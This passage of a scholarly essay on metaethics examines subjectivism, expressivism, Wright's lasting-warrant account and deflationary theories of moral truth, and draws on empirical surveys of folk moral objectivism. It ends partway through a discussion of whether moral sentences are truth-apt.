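3. Jack points at the Savoy hotel and says "I live there". Jill points at the Ritz and says "So do I". Jill can only mean that she lives at the Savoy, because the words she leaves out keep the reference they had when Jack used them. Now Ann says "Stealing is wrong" and Ben adds "So is gambling". By analogy, Ben should mean that Ann disapproves of gambling, which he plainly does not. This argument comes from Jason Stanley.

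Commenters on the post defended subjectivism. One pointed out that some phrases keep the original speaker's context when we report them. If a fan at Fenway Park in Boston says he roots for the home team, someone in a Pittsburgh ballpark can report that he "rooted for the home team" and mean Boston's team. Weatherson replied that "home team" varies in ways that moral words do not. "Everyone went to a local ball park and cheered for the home team" can be true if they all cheered for different teams. But it sounds like a truism that voters who all choose the most virtuous candidate will all choose the same person. If "virtuous" meant "approved of by the voter", this would often be false.

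Another commenter suggested that a subjectivist could accept the odd remark in the second argument and call it an exciting discovery that the contradiction is only apparent. Weatherson agreed that this reply would weaken his arguments, but it implies that speakers are systematically mistaken about their own moral words. He thought someone prepared to say this would do better to adopt Mackie's error theory.

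These arguments are strong against the view that "wrong" refers to the attitudes of whoever is speaking. They do not affect the relativist view that truth varies with the assessor, since on that view Ann cannot consistently say both that Ben spoke truly and that gambling is not wrong. They also do not affect the view that "wrong" means "such that people in general would disapprove of it", because that meaning does not change from speaker to speaker.

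### Disagreement

If Ann's "Gambling is wrong" and Ben's "Gambling is not wrong" are both reports about the speaker, both can be true, and Ann and Ben seem not to disagree. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit discuss a harder case in *A problem for expressivism* (1998). One person thinks we should aim at the greatest total happiness, and another thinks we should aim at the greatest average. They may agree about all the effects of a policy and know all about each other's attitudes, yet still disagree about whether the policy is right.

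Jackson and Pettit think that subjectivists can explain moral disagreement. Someone who says "I believe that Chicago will win the championship" and someone who says "I believe that Boston will win" may both be reporting their beliefs accurately, but they disagree because those beliefs conflict. In the same way, two people's moral attitudes may clash even if both report them truly.

Suikkanen reports Mark Schroeder's rejoinder that when Ann says gambling is wrong, Ben can reply "That is false", but if she has only reported her disapproval, he ought to admit that what she said is true. The comparison with the championship does not remove this difficulty, because Ann's belief is false if Chicago loses, whereas on the subjectivist's account her disapproval of gambling cannot be false. The clash of attitudes explains why Ann and Ben are opposed, but not why each thinks the other has said something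 untrue.

### Error

We are rarely mistaken about whether we disapprove of something, so simple subjectivism makes our moral claims almost infallible. It also seems to imply that an act could become wrong because I came to disapprove of it.

A subjectivist can answer the second point by saying that "wrong" refers to the attitudes the speaker actually has now. Someone who disapproves of slavery can then truly say "Slavery would be wrong even if I approved of it", since her present disapproval extends to situations where she has changed her mind. But she still cannot be mistaken about whether slavery is wrong unless she is mistaken about her own attitudes.

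A better answer replaces the speaker's present attitude with the one she would have after careful, informed reflection. She may not have reflected this way, so she may be wrong. This version needs an account of good reflection that doesn't define it as the kind that leads to true moral beliefs, since that would make the definition circular again. It also has to deal with people who reflect equally well and reach opposite conclusions.

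### Moral truth as lasting warrant

Wright's proposal is similar, but it concerns the justification of moral claims instead of the speaker's attitudes. A claim is assertible when the available information justifies making it by the standards of the relevant kind of discussion. Wright calls a claim superassertible if it is assertible in some state of information and remains so however we enlarge or improve that information. On his proposal, a moral claim is true if it is superassertible by moral standards, and only then.

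Suppose someone knows only ordinary cases of theft and concludes that stealing is always wrong. If she then hears of a parent who took bread to feed a starving child, and this removes her justification, her claim was assertible but not superassertible. "Stealing from the poor for fun is wrong" may remain justified whatever she could learn, which would make it superassertible.

Lasting warrant differs from belief because everybody might accept a claim that further thought would undermine, and a claim that nobody has considered might have a lasting justification. Wright can therefore allow for universal moral error, which the majority theory cannot. But his account still involves minds, because the standards for warrant are those that govern ordinary moral thinking.

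The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly took truth to be what is justified at an ideal limit of inquiry, when all the relevant information is in. Wright thinks such a limit may be a myth. His definition instead requires a justification that would endure as the investigation continued indefinitely.

Wright offers this as an account of truth in only some subjects. He compares truth with identity. "Is the same as" has one meaning, but what makes material objects the same over time is arguably their continuous path through space, while numbers are the same when the things they count can be paired off one to one. Similarly, the T-schema and a few other principles may govern "true" everywhere, although different things make claims true in different subjects. Lasting warrant suits subjects in which the idea of a truth that humans could never recognise makes no sense. Wright's example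 is comedy, since it is hard to see how a situation could be funny in a way that no human being could appreciate. He thinks many people would say much the same about morality, unless they believe that moral truth depends on God's will or on some incalculable total of social benefit.

Ordinary warrant does not satisfy the T-schema, as truth must. If the considerations about eating meat are evenly balanced, neither "Eating meat is wrong" nor "Eating meat is not wrong" is warranted today. But at least one of them must be true. By the T-schema, if "Eating meat is wrong" is not true, then eating meat is not wrong, and so "Eating meat is not wrong" is true. Wright hopes that lasting warrant will satisfy the schema.

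### Truth as the outcome of inquiry

A general difficulty faces anyone who equates truth with the outcome of inquiry and also accepts the T-schema. Suppose that a sentence is true if and only if ideal inquiry would arrive at it. The word "true" then drops out, and we get claims like this:

> There are conscious beings in the Andromeda galaxy if and only if ideal inquiry would conclude that there are.

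This is odd, because such beings might exist even if no inquiry could detect them. It is stranger still that, on this view, inquiry will never reach its ideal limit if and only if, at that limit, we would conclude that inquiry never reaches it.

Ordinary logic also creates a problem for defining truth as what inquiry would conclude. By the law of excluded middle, which says that every claim or its negation holds, Napoleon either died with an even number of hairs on his head or did not. By the T-schema, one of those two claims is then true. If truth is what inquiry would conclude, inquiry would discover which one, but it surely would not. Someone who defines truth this way therefore has to reject either the law of excluded middle or the T-schema. Rejecting the T-schema would mean allowing that there could be life in Andromeda although "There is life in Andromeda" is not true. Tarski thought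 his conception of truth was neutral between realists and their opponents, but it is not neutral when combined with the law of excluded middle.

Wright avoids part of this problem. His definition does not mention a limit, and he applies it only to subjects where the idea of an unrecognisable truth makes no sense, which excludes Andromeda and Napoleon's hair. But moral claims about particular acts depend on ordinary facts. If Napoleon betrayed a friend one night and every trace of it has vanished, then he did something wrong, and no inquiry would establish that he did. Wright could restrict the account to general principles, such as "betraying a friend is wrong", and explain the truth of claims about individual acts in two parts, one moral and one historical.

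For principles a problem remains. The T-schema turns Wright's account into this:

> Eating meat is wrong if and only if "Eating meat is wrong" has lasting warrant.

Suppose that neither "Eating meat is wrong" nor its negation has lasting warrant. On an account that defines moral truth as lasting warrant, the first sentence is then not true, so eating meat is not wrong. But then "Eating meat is not wrong" is true and so has lasting warrant, which contradicts the supposition. The argument does not use the law of excluded middle, so giving up that law does not block it. Someone who gives it up can at most decline to say that every moral question has an answer with lasting warrant, and she still cannot say of any particular question that it lacks one.

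The opposite case, in which both sides have lasting warrant, is just as bad, because the T-schema then implies that eating meat is wrong and that it is not. This could happen if two cultures reason well by different standards. Wright's proposal allows several views of those standards. On one, moral thinking gradually refines them and brings people together. On another, they belong to a particular culture, period or age group and need not converge. On this second view, we have to say whose standards provide the warrant, and the account becomes a form of group relativism. Wright suspects that disputes about animals, sexual morality and mercy killing need not involve any failure of reasoning. If he is right, then given the T-schema we must either relativize truth in these disputes or trust that further thought would settle them.

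### Does expressivism collapse into subjectivism?

Expressivists hope to avoid the objections to subjectivism by denying that moral sentences report attitudes. Jackson and Pettit argue that expressivists cannot avoid subjectivism. Their four-step argument uses a point about words from John Locke.

1. "Wrong" is a conventional sign that speakers use intentionally. It is not an involuntary one, like a yawn.
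2. People cannot agree to use a word for something they do not recognise. Nobody could agree to call a certain shape "Fred" without being allowed to see which shape it was.
3. If speakers use "wrong" to express a certain attitude, they must therefore be able to recognise that attitude in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe that they have it.
4. That belief is true or false. So "Stealing is wrong" is true if the speaker has the attitude and false otherwise, as subjectivists say.

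The natural reply is that expressing a state of mind is different from reporting it. "Snow is white" expresses the speaker's belief that snow is white, but it is true if and only if snow is white, whatever the speaker believes. Jackson and Pettit accept this distinction but deny that it helps expressivists, because a speaker who expresses a belief still reports what she believes. If disapproval worked the same way, "Stealing is wrong" would report the object of the disapproval, presumably that people steal, and no expressivist wants that result.

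They grant that the exclamation "Boo!" has no truth condition, but only because the convention linking it to our feelings is too loose, and they think moral words are more precise. They argue that the command "Shut the door" does have a truth condition, because saying it amounts to saying "I command that the door be shut", which is true if the speaker gives the command.

The weak step is the last one. According to Suikkanen, Michael Ridge showed that it relies on the unstated premise that if sincerely uttering a sentence requires believing that p, then the sentence is true if and only if p. "Grass is green" is a counterexample. To say it sincerely, I may need to believe that I believe that grass is green, but the sentence is about grass. James Dreier added that if the conditions for properly using a sentence were its truth conditions, then "Abortion is wrong; therefore I have at least one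 moral attitude" would be a valid argument, as would "Open the door! Therefore I have commanded something." Neither is valid. *Assertion Conditions and Truth-Conditionality* (van Roojen 2018) describes a similar defence, that moral sentences conventionally imply that the speaker has an attitude, but only their stated content affects their truth.

Jackson and Pettit later answered that an agreement to use a word when we have a certain belief must be an agreement to use it for what we believe. The example of grass seems to refute this too. Their challenge still has some force, because an expressivist must explain what "Stealing is wrong" does say.

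Suikkanen thinks that these replies succeed but that a different argument leads expressivists back to the moral half of subjectivism. It does not mention truth:

1. Stealing is wrong if and only if I can now make a correct statement by saying "Stealing is wrong".
2. For an expressivist, I can make a correct statement with those words if and only if I can say them sincerely.
3. I can say them sincerely if and only if I disapprove of stealing.
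4. So stealing is wrong if and only if I disapprove of stealing.

Expressivists will reject the second line, since they regard a sincere racist's moral statements as incorrect. Suikkanen asks what "incorrect" means here. If it means that the statement fails to match the moral facts, expressivists have given up their view. If it means that making the statement is immoral, that is the wrong sort of fault, because a correct statement can be immoral to make, as when you tell a murderer where your friend is hiding.

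However, the argument seems to use "correct" in two senses. Suppose a hypocrite who does not mind slavery says "Slavery is wrong". His statement is correct by the first line, because slavery is wrong, but incorrect by the second, because he is insincere. An expressivist can say that the first line concerns whether to agree with a statement and the second concerns whether the speaker has used the words honestly. The expressivist must then explain the first kind of correctness without appealing to moral facts.

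### What ordinary speakers mean

If subjectivists and realists disagree about how to translate ethical claims, it is reasonable to ask the people who make those claims. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, facts, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. The answers varied greatly among the ethical statements. 61% said it was true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, but 92% called a statement about the permissibility of abortion an opinion.

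Goodwin and Darley then told the students that someone else had disagreed with them about statements they held firm views on, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether perhaps neither was. Of 100 responses about ethics, 50 were fully objectivist, meaning that the student had called the statement true or false and thought that anyone who disagreed was mistaken. Only 11 combined "true" or "false" with "neither need be mistaken", which fits subjectivism best. In a second experiment with 76 participants, the researchers asked whether there could be a correct answer, and 107 of 152 responses were fully objectivist. A later review, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, gives a less objectivist reading of the same data. Almost half of the answers to the first kind of question, and almost 30% of the answers about disagreement, matched the option that the researchers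 had associated with subjectivism.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to improve on this method. They taught participants the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about morality, tested their understanding, and offered separate answers for relativism, subjectivism, error theory and expressivism. They surveyed 172 people and kept 117 after excluding careless responses. Participants rejected objective moral truth in 77% of answers about morality in general and 89% of answers about particular moral claims. Most of these answers favoured cultural relativism or individual subjectivism. On a separate question, about three quarters of responses treated moral sentences as true or false.

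At face value, these results suggest that many Americans treat belief as part of the truth conditions of moral sentences. But the subjectivist option in one task was that an action is wrong only if "you yourself believe that it is morally wrong". Because of the regress, this cannot be what "wrong" means, so participants who chose it were at best endorsing a theory about what makes acts wrong. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that most tasks also offered four non-objectivist answers and only two objectivist ones.

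In *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2022), Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra asked 409 people whether it is possible to be mistaken about various questions. One answer was that a person can fail to grasp the objective truth, and another was that a person can only fail to grasp their own or their culture's beliefs. The first answer made up 45% of responses about morality in general and 28% of responses about particular moral claims. These figures are weak evidence against moral realism, because the first answer also made up only 46% of responses about three scientific statements, including "The earth is flat". It is hard to believe that most people think the shape of the earth depends on opinion, so many participants probably understood the question in some other way.

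Bush and Moss think this happens in nearly all such research. They reread the explanations that Goodwin and Darley's participants gave for the disagreements. Goodwin and Darley had excluded only seven of 102 responses because the participant did not see the disagreement as moral. By Bush and Moss's count, about 41% of the explanations attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as the researchers intended, 44% did not, and 15% were unclear. One participant, asked about shooting into a crowd, supposed that the other person was imagining a threat from which people needed protection, and someone who answers "neither of us is mistaken" for this reason is not a relativist.

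More recently, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Folk Moral Objectivism* that people are objectivists about harmful acts they regard as unjust. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier studies as showing that people do not consistently treat moral questions either as objective or as relative. If people do treat abortion and robbery differently in this way, no single translation of "wrong" will fit everything they say about morality, unless some of what they say is a mistaken theory about a word they use correctly. Weatherson's examples suggest a way to separate people's use of the word from their theories about it, because a person can notice that a remark about gambling contradicts itself without understanding any metaethics. But his evidence was his own judgments about what sounds right in English and those of a few other philosophers.

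## Expressivism and the disquotational argument for moral truth

Subjectivists take moral truth to consist in somebody's attitudes, and Wright takes it to consist in lasting warrant. Deflationists think truth does not consist in anything, in ethics or elsewhere, so they see nothing to add to the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong". If they are right, anyone who condemns stealing can call the sentence true without working out what makes moral claims true. Many expressivists now welcome this conclusion, but it was a serious problem for Ayer, who held a deflationary view of truth but denied that "Stealing is wrong" can be true.

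### Sentences or propositions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), Quine gave the first fully developed deflationary theory. He observed that putting a sentence about snow in quotation marks makes a name for that sentence, and adding "is true" cancels the quotation marks. "By calling the sentence true," he wrote, "we call snow white." Quine doubted that propositions exist, so he applied "true" to sentences, and only to those whose truth does not vary with the occasion. This excludes "It is Tuesday today" and "I am hungry", but not "July 20, 2004 is a Tuesday".

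Field asked in 1972 for a physical account of how words refer to things, but he later developed a disquotational theory of truth. On this theory, calling a sentence true has the same content for a speaker as the sentence itself, so the word "true" applies only to sentences that the speaker understands. Someone who knows no French can remove the quotation marks from "Voler est mal" but will not understand the result.

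In *Truth* (1998), Horwich applies "true" to propositions and calls his theory minimalism. Its basic principles are the claims of the form "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". A sentence is true if it expresses a true proposition. People can therefore call "Voler est mal" true without understanding it, for example because they trust the person who said it.

Horwich accepts that truth is a property but denies that, like magnetism and diabetes, it has an underlying nature to discover. It is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of Venezuela's political history, and it is true that the earth revolves around the sun because of the physics of the solar system. Deflationists see no further explanation that covers both. By the same reasoning, if it is true that stealing is wrong, it is true because of whatever makes stealing wrong.

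### Why we need the word "true"

Horwich argues that the word "true" is useful even if "'Snow is white' is true" amounts to "Snow is white", because it lets us endorse claims that we cannot state. He imagines that he trusts Oscar's judgement about food but did not catch Oscar's latest remark, which was that eels are good. He can't endorse the remark by repeating it, but he can say "What Oscar said is true". If he later learns what the remark was, he can infer that eels are good.

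We also need the word "true" to generalise. "Everything Sam believes about stealing is true" and "Everything Smith says is true" each stand for an endless list of conditionals. We could not shorten these lists without "true", because English has no ordinary pronoun that can replace a whole sentence, as "he" can replace "Smith". Most deflationists think that this is why we have the word. It is equally useful in ethics, since someone can say "Much of what my parents taught me about right and wrong is true" without being ready to list the lessons.

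### Doing without satisfaction

Tarski used T-sentences to test definitions of truth, and his own definition relied on satisfaction. Disquotationalists and minimalists keep the T-sentences and drop the definition. They do not use the truth predicate to explain how the truth of "Something is wrong" depends on which things satisfy "x is wrong". They also read "if and only if" more strongly than Tarski, who required only that the two sides of a T-sentence be both true or both false. Horwich thinks the two sides could not have differed in truth value, and Field thinks they have the same content for the speaker.

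Without satisfaction, it is harder to prove general laws about truth. In the small language L, the T-sentences let us prove that "(stealing is wrong or not stealing is wrong)" is true, and we can do the same for any other example. But we can't prove from the T-sentences alone that every sentence of the form "(A or not A)" is true, because a proof uses only finitely many premises and L has infinitely many sentences. The eight clauses do give this result, because they imply that a kind of action satisfies "(A or not A)" if and only if it either satisfies A or does not, which is always the case.

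Tarski recognised that T-sentences alone do not prove generalisations about truth. To remedy this, Field would let people reason with the schema itself as well as its instances. Horwich thinks that once we see how to prove one instance of a general law, we can see that we could prove any other, and that this justifies the law. Critics have argued that neither theory can justify its generalisations so easily.

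Kemp (2024), in *Quine's Tarskian Angle on Truth*, argues that Quine was not a deflationist, because he wanted generalisations about truth. Quine did write that "truth is disquotation", but Kemp thinks he was describing what happens when we call a single quoted sentence true. To explain general claims about truth, Quine relied on Tarski's notion of satisfaction. The argument for moral truth does not depend on whether Kemp is right about Quine, because it uses only single T-sentences, which both deflationists and Tarski's followers accept.

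### The quick route

McDonald, in *Does Moral Discourse Require Robust Truth?*, describes a "quick route" from any deflationary theory to moral truth. One of his examples is about rape:

1. Rape is wrong.
2. "Rape is wrong" is true if and only if rape is wrong.
3. So "Rape is wrong" is true.

Anyone who sincerely says that rape is wrong has asserted line 1, and anyone who understands the word "true" will accept line 2. The speaker must therefore grant line 3.

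The minimalist version replaces the quoted sentence with "the proposition that rape is wrong", so it must also assume that the sentence expresses a proposition. McDonald considers this the natural assumption, since people use moral sentences in all the ordinary contexts where they use other meaningful sentences. He finds the same argument in the prosentential theory, a deflationary theory on which "That is true" works like a pronoun. If Larry says that great inequalities of wealth are unjust and Barry answers "That is true", Barry has also said that they are unjust.

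No line of the argument mentions belief. The speaker presumably believes that rape is wrong, but line 1 is about rape. If we replaced line 1 with "I believe that rape is wrong", line 3 would no longer follow. The speaker's belief explains why they have to accept the conclusion, but it isn't a premise. The argument also cannot settle a moral dispute, since people on both sides can use it to call their own claims true.

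### Ayer's two claims

Ayer wrote that saying it is true that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* says only that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. He also argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* that "Stealing money is wrong" expresses no proposition that could be true or false. These claims seem to conflict. If "true" adds nothing, then calling "Stealing is wrong" true says only that stealing is wrong, and Ayer had no objection to people saying that. McGinn noticed the tension in 1984, and Paul Boghossian made it well known in his 1990 article *The Status of Content*.

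We can derive a contradiction from Ayer's claim that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Let s be the sentence "Stealing is wrong".

1. s is not true. (This is half of Ayer's claim.)
2. s is true if and only if stealing is wrong. (This is the T-sentence for s.)
3. So stealing is not wrong. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. "Stealing is not wrong" is true if and only if stealing is not wrong. (This is the T-sentence for the negation of s.)
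5. So "Stealing is not wrong" is true. (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. A sentence is false if its negation is true, so s is false.

Line 6 contradicts the other half of Ayer's claim, that s is not false.

Line 3 is already a problem for Ayer, who thought that a philosophical account of moral language should make no moral pronouncements. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this the basis of a general attack in 1996. As Swan (2002) reconstructs the argument in *Emotivism and Deflationary Truth*, emotivists, who like Ayer hold that moral judgments express emotions, say that a moral claim is neither true nor false. This commits them to saying that it is not true, and therefore that it is false, which is itself a moral position. Someone who thinks moral sentences cannot be true or false might object to the step from "not true" to "false", but lines 2 to 6 justify it.

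The derivation also applies to people with no opinion on the moral question. Schroeder (2008), in *The Moral Truth*, points out that the quick route doesn't apply to them, because it begins with a moral claim that the speaker accepts. Someone undecided about eating meat could apparently deny that there is any truth of the matter. But given the T-sentences, saying that "Eating meat is wrong" is not true commits them to the view that eating meat is not wrong. They can say that they don't know whether the sentence or its negation is true, but they can't say that neither is.

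We could block the derivation by changing the logic. The logician JC Beall distinguishes two kinds of negation. With strong negation, "not s" is true only if s is false. With weak negation, "not s" is true whenever s is not true, even if it is not false. Line 1 then implies only the weak version of line 3, and line 6 does not follow. Replacing the T-schema with Glanzberg's two rules also blocks line 3, because neither rule lets us infer the negation of a sentence from the claim that it is not true.

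Neither change helps anyone who condemns stealing, since the quick route does not use negation. A person who says "Stealing is wrong" must still call the sentence true, so they cannot agree with Ayer that it is not true. Ayer and his successors need a different reply.

### Keeping moral sentences out of the schema

"Ouch!" is neither true nor false, and saying so leads to no contradiction, because "'Ouch!' is true if and only if ouch" is not a sentence. If "Stealing is wrong" is a disguised exclamation, then lines 2 and 4 are not genuine T-sentences and the derivation cannot start. McDonald thinks this was Ayer's position and that Boghossian overlooked it.

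On McDonald's reading, Ayer's verificationism keeps moral sentences out of the schema. Ayer held that a sentence makes a statement only if it is true by definition or if observation could count for or against it. He thought moral sentences fail this test because people have conflicting intuitions about right and wrong, and no observation can decide between them. He also argued that we cannot make moral sentences testable by translating them into claims about approval or happiness, because someone who says that a generally approved act is wrong does not contradict himself.

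Few philosophers now accept verificationism. McDonald argues that deflationists need not accept it and therefore should not deny that moral sentences express propositions. This goes too far, since someone could deny that they do for another reason. Ayer himself sometimes treated unverifiability as the consequence, writing that moral sentences, like a cry of pain, are unverifiable "because they do not express genuine propositions". A philosopher could drop verificationism and still hold that moral sentences express feelings and so are not truth-apt, perhaps on the ground that only sentences that express beliefs are.

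Ayer's account also excludes fewer moral sentences from being true or false than he suggested. He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", with a tone of horror added. Schroeder points out that the first sentence should then be true whenever the second is. But Robin Hood would accept that he stole the money and deny that he acted wrongly. On Ayer's account, the claim he denies is true simply because he stole the money.

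Swan defends emotivism by separating two theories that Boghossian combines. A deflationary theory of truth is about what the word "true" does. A deflationary theory of truth-aptitude holds that every sentence that fits grammatically into the T-schema can be true or false. Someone can accept the first theory without the second by holding that the schema covers everything there is to say about truth but applies only to descriptive sentences.

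This reply rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but emotivists must still explain why a sentence that looks descriptive does not describe anything. Until they do, their opponents can reasonably point out that "It is true that stealing is wrong" is ordinary English and "It is true that ouch" is not.

Swan prefers instead to defend emotivism as a theory about what people do when they make moral claims, not a theory about truth. A person can express disapproval with a sentence that is truth-apt by the grammatical standard. Dworkin's argument would then fail at its first step, because emotivists would not have to say that moral claims are neither true nor false.

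Swan's proposal is hard to accept as an interpretation of Ayer. Swan thinks Ayer described emotivism without mentioning truth or falsity, and quotes a passage about stealing that mentions neither. But in the next paragraph Ayer writes that "Stealing money is wrong" expresses no proposition "which can be either true or false". The proposal works better as a revision of Ayer's theory, and it comes close to what later expressivists have done.

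### A richer notion of truth

Boghossian concluded instead that anyone who denies that some area of discourse states facts must think that "true" stands for a real property, and that being meaningful and declarative is not enough to make a sentence a candidate for it. An emotivist could then give up deflationism and say that moral sentences are not candidates for this property.

Emotivists cannot escape the difficulty just by adopting a richer notion of truth, because philosophers with richer notions accept T-sentences too. *Deflationism, Truth-Aptness and Non-Factualism* reports an argument to this effect by Scott Soames. Suppose a philosopher says that a certain act is wrong, and John has said the same. By the T-sentence, what John said is true, whether truth is correspondence with facts or something more minimal. So the conflict arises for emotivists on any reasonable conception of truth.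 A richer notion helps only if it gives them a reason to exclude moral sentences from the schema.

McDonald adds that a richer notion of truth would make it harder to keep calling moral claims true. On a causal theory of the kind Field hoped for in 1972, moral claims would be true only if wrongness had causes or effects, which only some moral realists believe. This is not a problem for emotivists who, like Ayer, were never trying to defend moral truth. They can agree that moral truth would require a property with causes or effects, and take this as a reason to deny that moral sentences have truth conditions.

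Field tried to distinguish factual from non-factual discourse while remaining a deflationist. In a 1994 article, *Disquotational Truth and Factually Defective Discourse*, he kept the disquotational notion of truth and, as *True as Ambiguous* explains, added a "determinate" or "straightforward" one. Someone who condemns stealing can then call "Stealing is wrong" disquotationally true but deny that it is straightforwardly true or false. This avoids the contradiction as long as straightforward truth does not obey the T-schema. If it did, we could repeat lines 1 to 6 with "straightforwardly true" in place of "true".

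McDonald objects that Field's revision makes deflationism more complicated, and that deflationists were supposed to be describing how ordinary people use "true". Ordinary speakers do not seem to have a second notion of truth that takes a philosophical theory to understand. The objection is fair if Field is trying to describe everyday speech. But emotivists only need a way to state their own view, and Field gives them one. They still have to explain what makes a sentence straightforwardly true, and why no moral sentence is.

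### Accepting moral truth

The remaining option for expressivists is to agree that moral sentences can be true. Charles Stevenson, who developed emotivism alongside Ayer, later did so, as have Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the leading expressivists of the next generation. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard considers the possibility that minimalists are right about truth, in which case claiming that it is true that pain is bad is just claiming that pain is bad. Gibbard can then accept that it is true, "so long as, indeed, pain is bad", and can also say that he genuinely believes it. His expressivism is a theory of what that belief consists in.

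On this view, approval and disapproval help explain moral thought but are not part of the truth conditions of moral claims. Gibbard would explain what it is to think that pain is bad by describing a state of mind, but the only truth condition he can give for that thought is that pain is bad.

Schroeder compares this change of position to a dispute in theology. Nicolas Malebranche held that God directly causes everything that happens. Someone could disagree with him by being an atheist or by believing in a God who does less. Ayer resembles the atheist, since he denied that there are moral truths. Blackburn and Gibbard accept moral truths but do not use them to explain what moral sentences mean.

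McDonald argues that expressivists should make this choice. He begins with grammar, where "Killing is wrong" seems to ascribe wrongness to killing just as "The Earth is round" ascribes roundness to the Earth. Grammar can mislead, since we do things for Susan's sake without thinking there is an object called a sake. But Quine noted that "sake" occurs only in a few fixed phrases and that we never refer back to a sake as "it". Moral words are not restricted in this way. For example, we can say that Lester cares about economic justice and Chester couldn't care less about it.

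McDonald next argues that if no moral sentence is true, nobody knows that torturing children is wrong, because nobody can know something that is not true. Ayer would have accepted this consequence, but most people are far more certain that torturing children is wrong than they are of any theory of language. McDonald also argues that only true premises and conclusions allow us to explain why some moral arguments are valid.

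Finally, he thinks expressivists lose nothing they care about. They have traditionally denied that moral properties have any causal role, and have held that moral judgments move people to act because they involve something like a desire. Neither claim is about truth. Horwich gave similar advice in a review of Gibbard's earlier work, suggesting that expressivism would be better off without the claim that moral judgments are not true. But an expressivist who accepts moral truths, facts and beliefs is harder to tell apart from a realist.

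The argument from grammar is the weakest of these, as a puzzle by Dreier shows. He invents an adjective, "hiyo", and stipulates that people say "Bob is hiyo" to do what they now do with "Hey, Bob!" The sentence is declarative, and "It is true that Bob is hiyo" is grammatical. If grammar were enough, anyone willing to call out to Bob would have to grant that "Bob is hiyo" is true. But we have no idea what it would be for Bob to be hiyo, or what "Everyone who isn't hiyo is boring" could mean. An expressivist therefore needs more than the grammar of "Stealing is wrong" to show that the sentence can be true.

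According to Schroeder, the best answer so far is Gibbard's. A truth-apt sentence has to express a state of mind that people can agree or disagree with. Nobody can disagree with a headache, or with someone's calling out to Bob. Stevenson had argued that beliefs are not the only states people can disagree with. If one of us intends that we go to the symphony tonight and the other intends that we go to the cinema, we disagree about what to do, even if we have all the same beliefs about concerts and films. Gibbard thinks that disapproval is like this, so someone who disapproves of stealing money disagrees with someone who disapproves of not stealing it.

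The expressivist needs two conditions for a sentence to be true or false: it must be declarative, and it must express a state of mind that allows disagreement. The second condition is not enough by itself, because "Let's go to the cinema!" expresses an intention that others can disagree with but is neither true nor false. "Stealing is wrong" meets both conditions if disapproval is the kind of attitude Gibbard takes it to be. "Boo, stealing!" fails because it is not declarative, even though it expresses disapproval. "Bob is hiyo" is declarative but expresses no such state of mind. Blackburn calls the larger task "earning the right" to talk of moral truth, and it includes showing that expressivists can explain which moral arguments are valid.

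## Whether only sentences that express beliefs can be true

Under Gibbard's test, a sentence is truth-apt, meaning it can be true or false, if people can disagree with the state of mind it expresses. Under a stricter test, that state must be a belief. If moral sentences fail the stricter test, they have no truth conditions. This is the strongest reason to think that an account of moral truth has to mention belief somewhere, because we could not write the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" until we knew what kind of mental state a moral judgment is.

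The T-schema cannot settle whether only sentences that express beliefs can be true, because it applies only once we have put a suitable sentence into it. In 1994 the philosopher John O'Leary-Hawthorne asked which English sentences are suitable. As Hengst (2022) reports in *Expressing Moral Belief*, he concluded that the schema does not contain everything we need to know about truth, since it does not answer this question.

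### Grammar and standards of use

Wright and Horwich think we can say which sentences are truth-apt without a theory of the mind. On Wright's version of the answer, which Boghossian had set out in 1990, a sentence can be true or false if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes sense inside longer constructions, such as "Stealing is not wrong", "If stealing is wrong, then hiding stolen goods is wrong" and "Sam believes that stealing is wrong".
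2. Speakers acknowledge standards for when they are justified in using it.

"Stealing is wrong" clearly meets the grammatical condition. It also meets the condition about standards, since a moral opinion is not acceptable just because someone feels comfortable with it. Wright points out that moral opinions have to survive criticism by quite refined standards, and that moral arguments can be difficult and have surprising conclusions. The view that these two conditions are enough is called "disciplined syntacticism", a name from Lenman's *Disciplined syntacticism and moral expressivism* (2003).

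Boghossian used the deflationary view of truth to derive the conditions a sentence must meet to be capable of being true. If calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, then any sentence that is fit to assert is fit to call true. A sentence must be meaningful and declarative to be fit to assert, and Boghossian saw no reason for a deflationist to require more.

Wright is not a deflationist, so he needs a different argument. He lists some principles that he thinks govern the word "true" in every subject. They include the T-schema and the following:

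- To assert something is to present it as true.
- If a claim can be true or false, so can its negation.
- A claim may be justified without being true.
- Truth does not come in degrees.
- A claim that is ever true is always true.

Wright holds that any word that obeys all these principles is a word for truth, and that we can define such a word wherever sentences meet the two conditions. He concludes that expressivists cannot justifiably deny that moral sentences can be true or false.

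The two conditions seem to count too many sentences as capable of being true. Dreier's sentence "Bob is hiyo" fits grammatically into longer sentences, and it has a clear standard of use, since speakers are supposed to say it only when calling out to Bob. But like "Hey, Bob!", it is not the kind of sentence that can be true.

The grammatical condition may also be too strict. Hengst points out that a language could consist only of simple sentences such as "Snow is white" and "Grass is green", with no words for "not" or "if". Its speakers could not put these sentences inside longer ones, yet the sentences could surely be true.

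It is also unclear which standards of use matter for truth-aptness. People should normally say "Bob will shut the door" only if they believe that he will. An employer who uses these words to give Bob an order should also intend to get the door shut, but that requirement has nothing to do with truth. The obvious way to identify the relevant standard is as the one that requires speakers to believe what they say. But then an account of truth-aptness that was meant to avoid relying on belief would rely on it.

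### The reply of Jackson, Oppy and Smith

Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994), in *Minimalism and Truth Aptness*, take no side on whether truth is minimal, but argue that truth-aptness is not. We can set out their reasoning like this:

1. A sentence is truth-apt only if speakers can use it to express a belief.
2. A state of mind is a belief only if it plays a distinctive role in thought and action.
3. Whether moral judgments play that role is a substantive question, and no theory of truth answers it.
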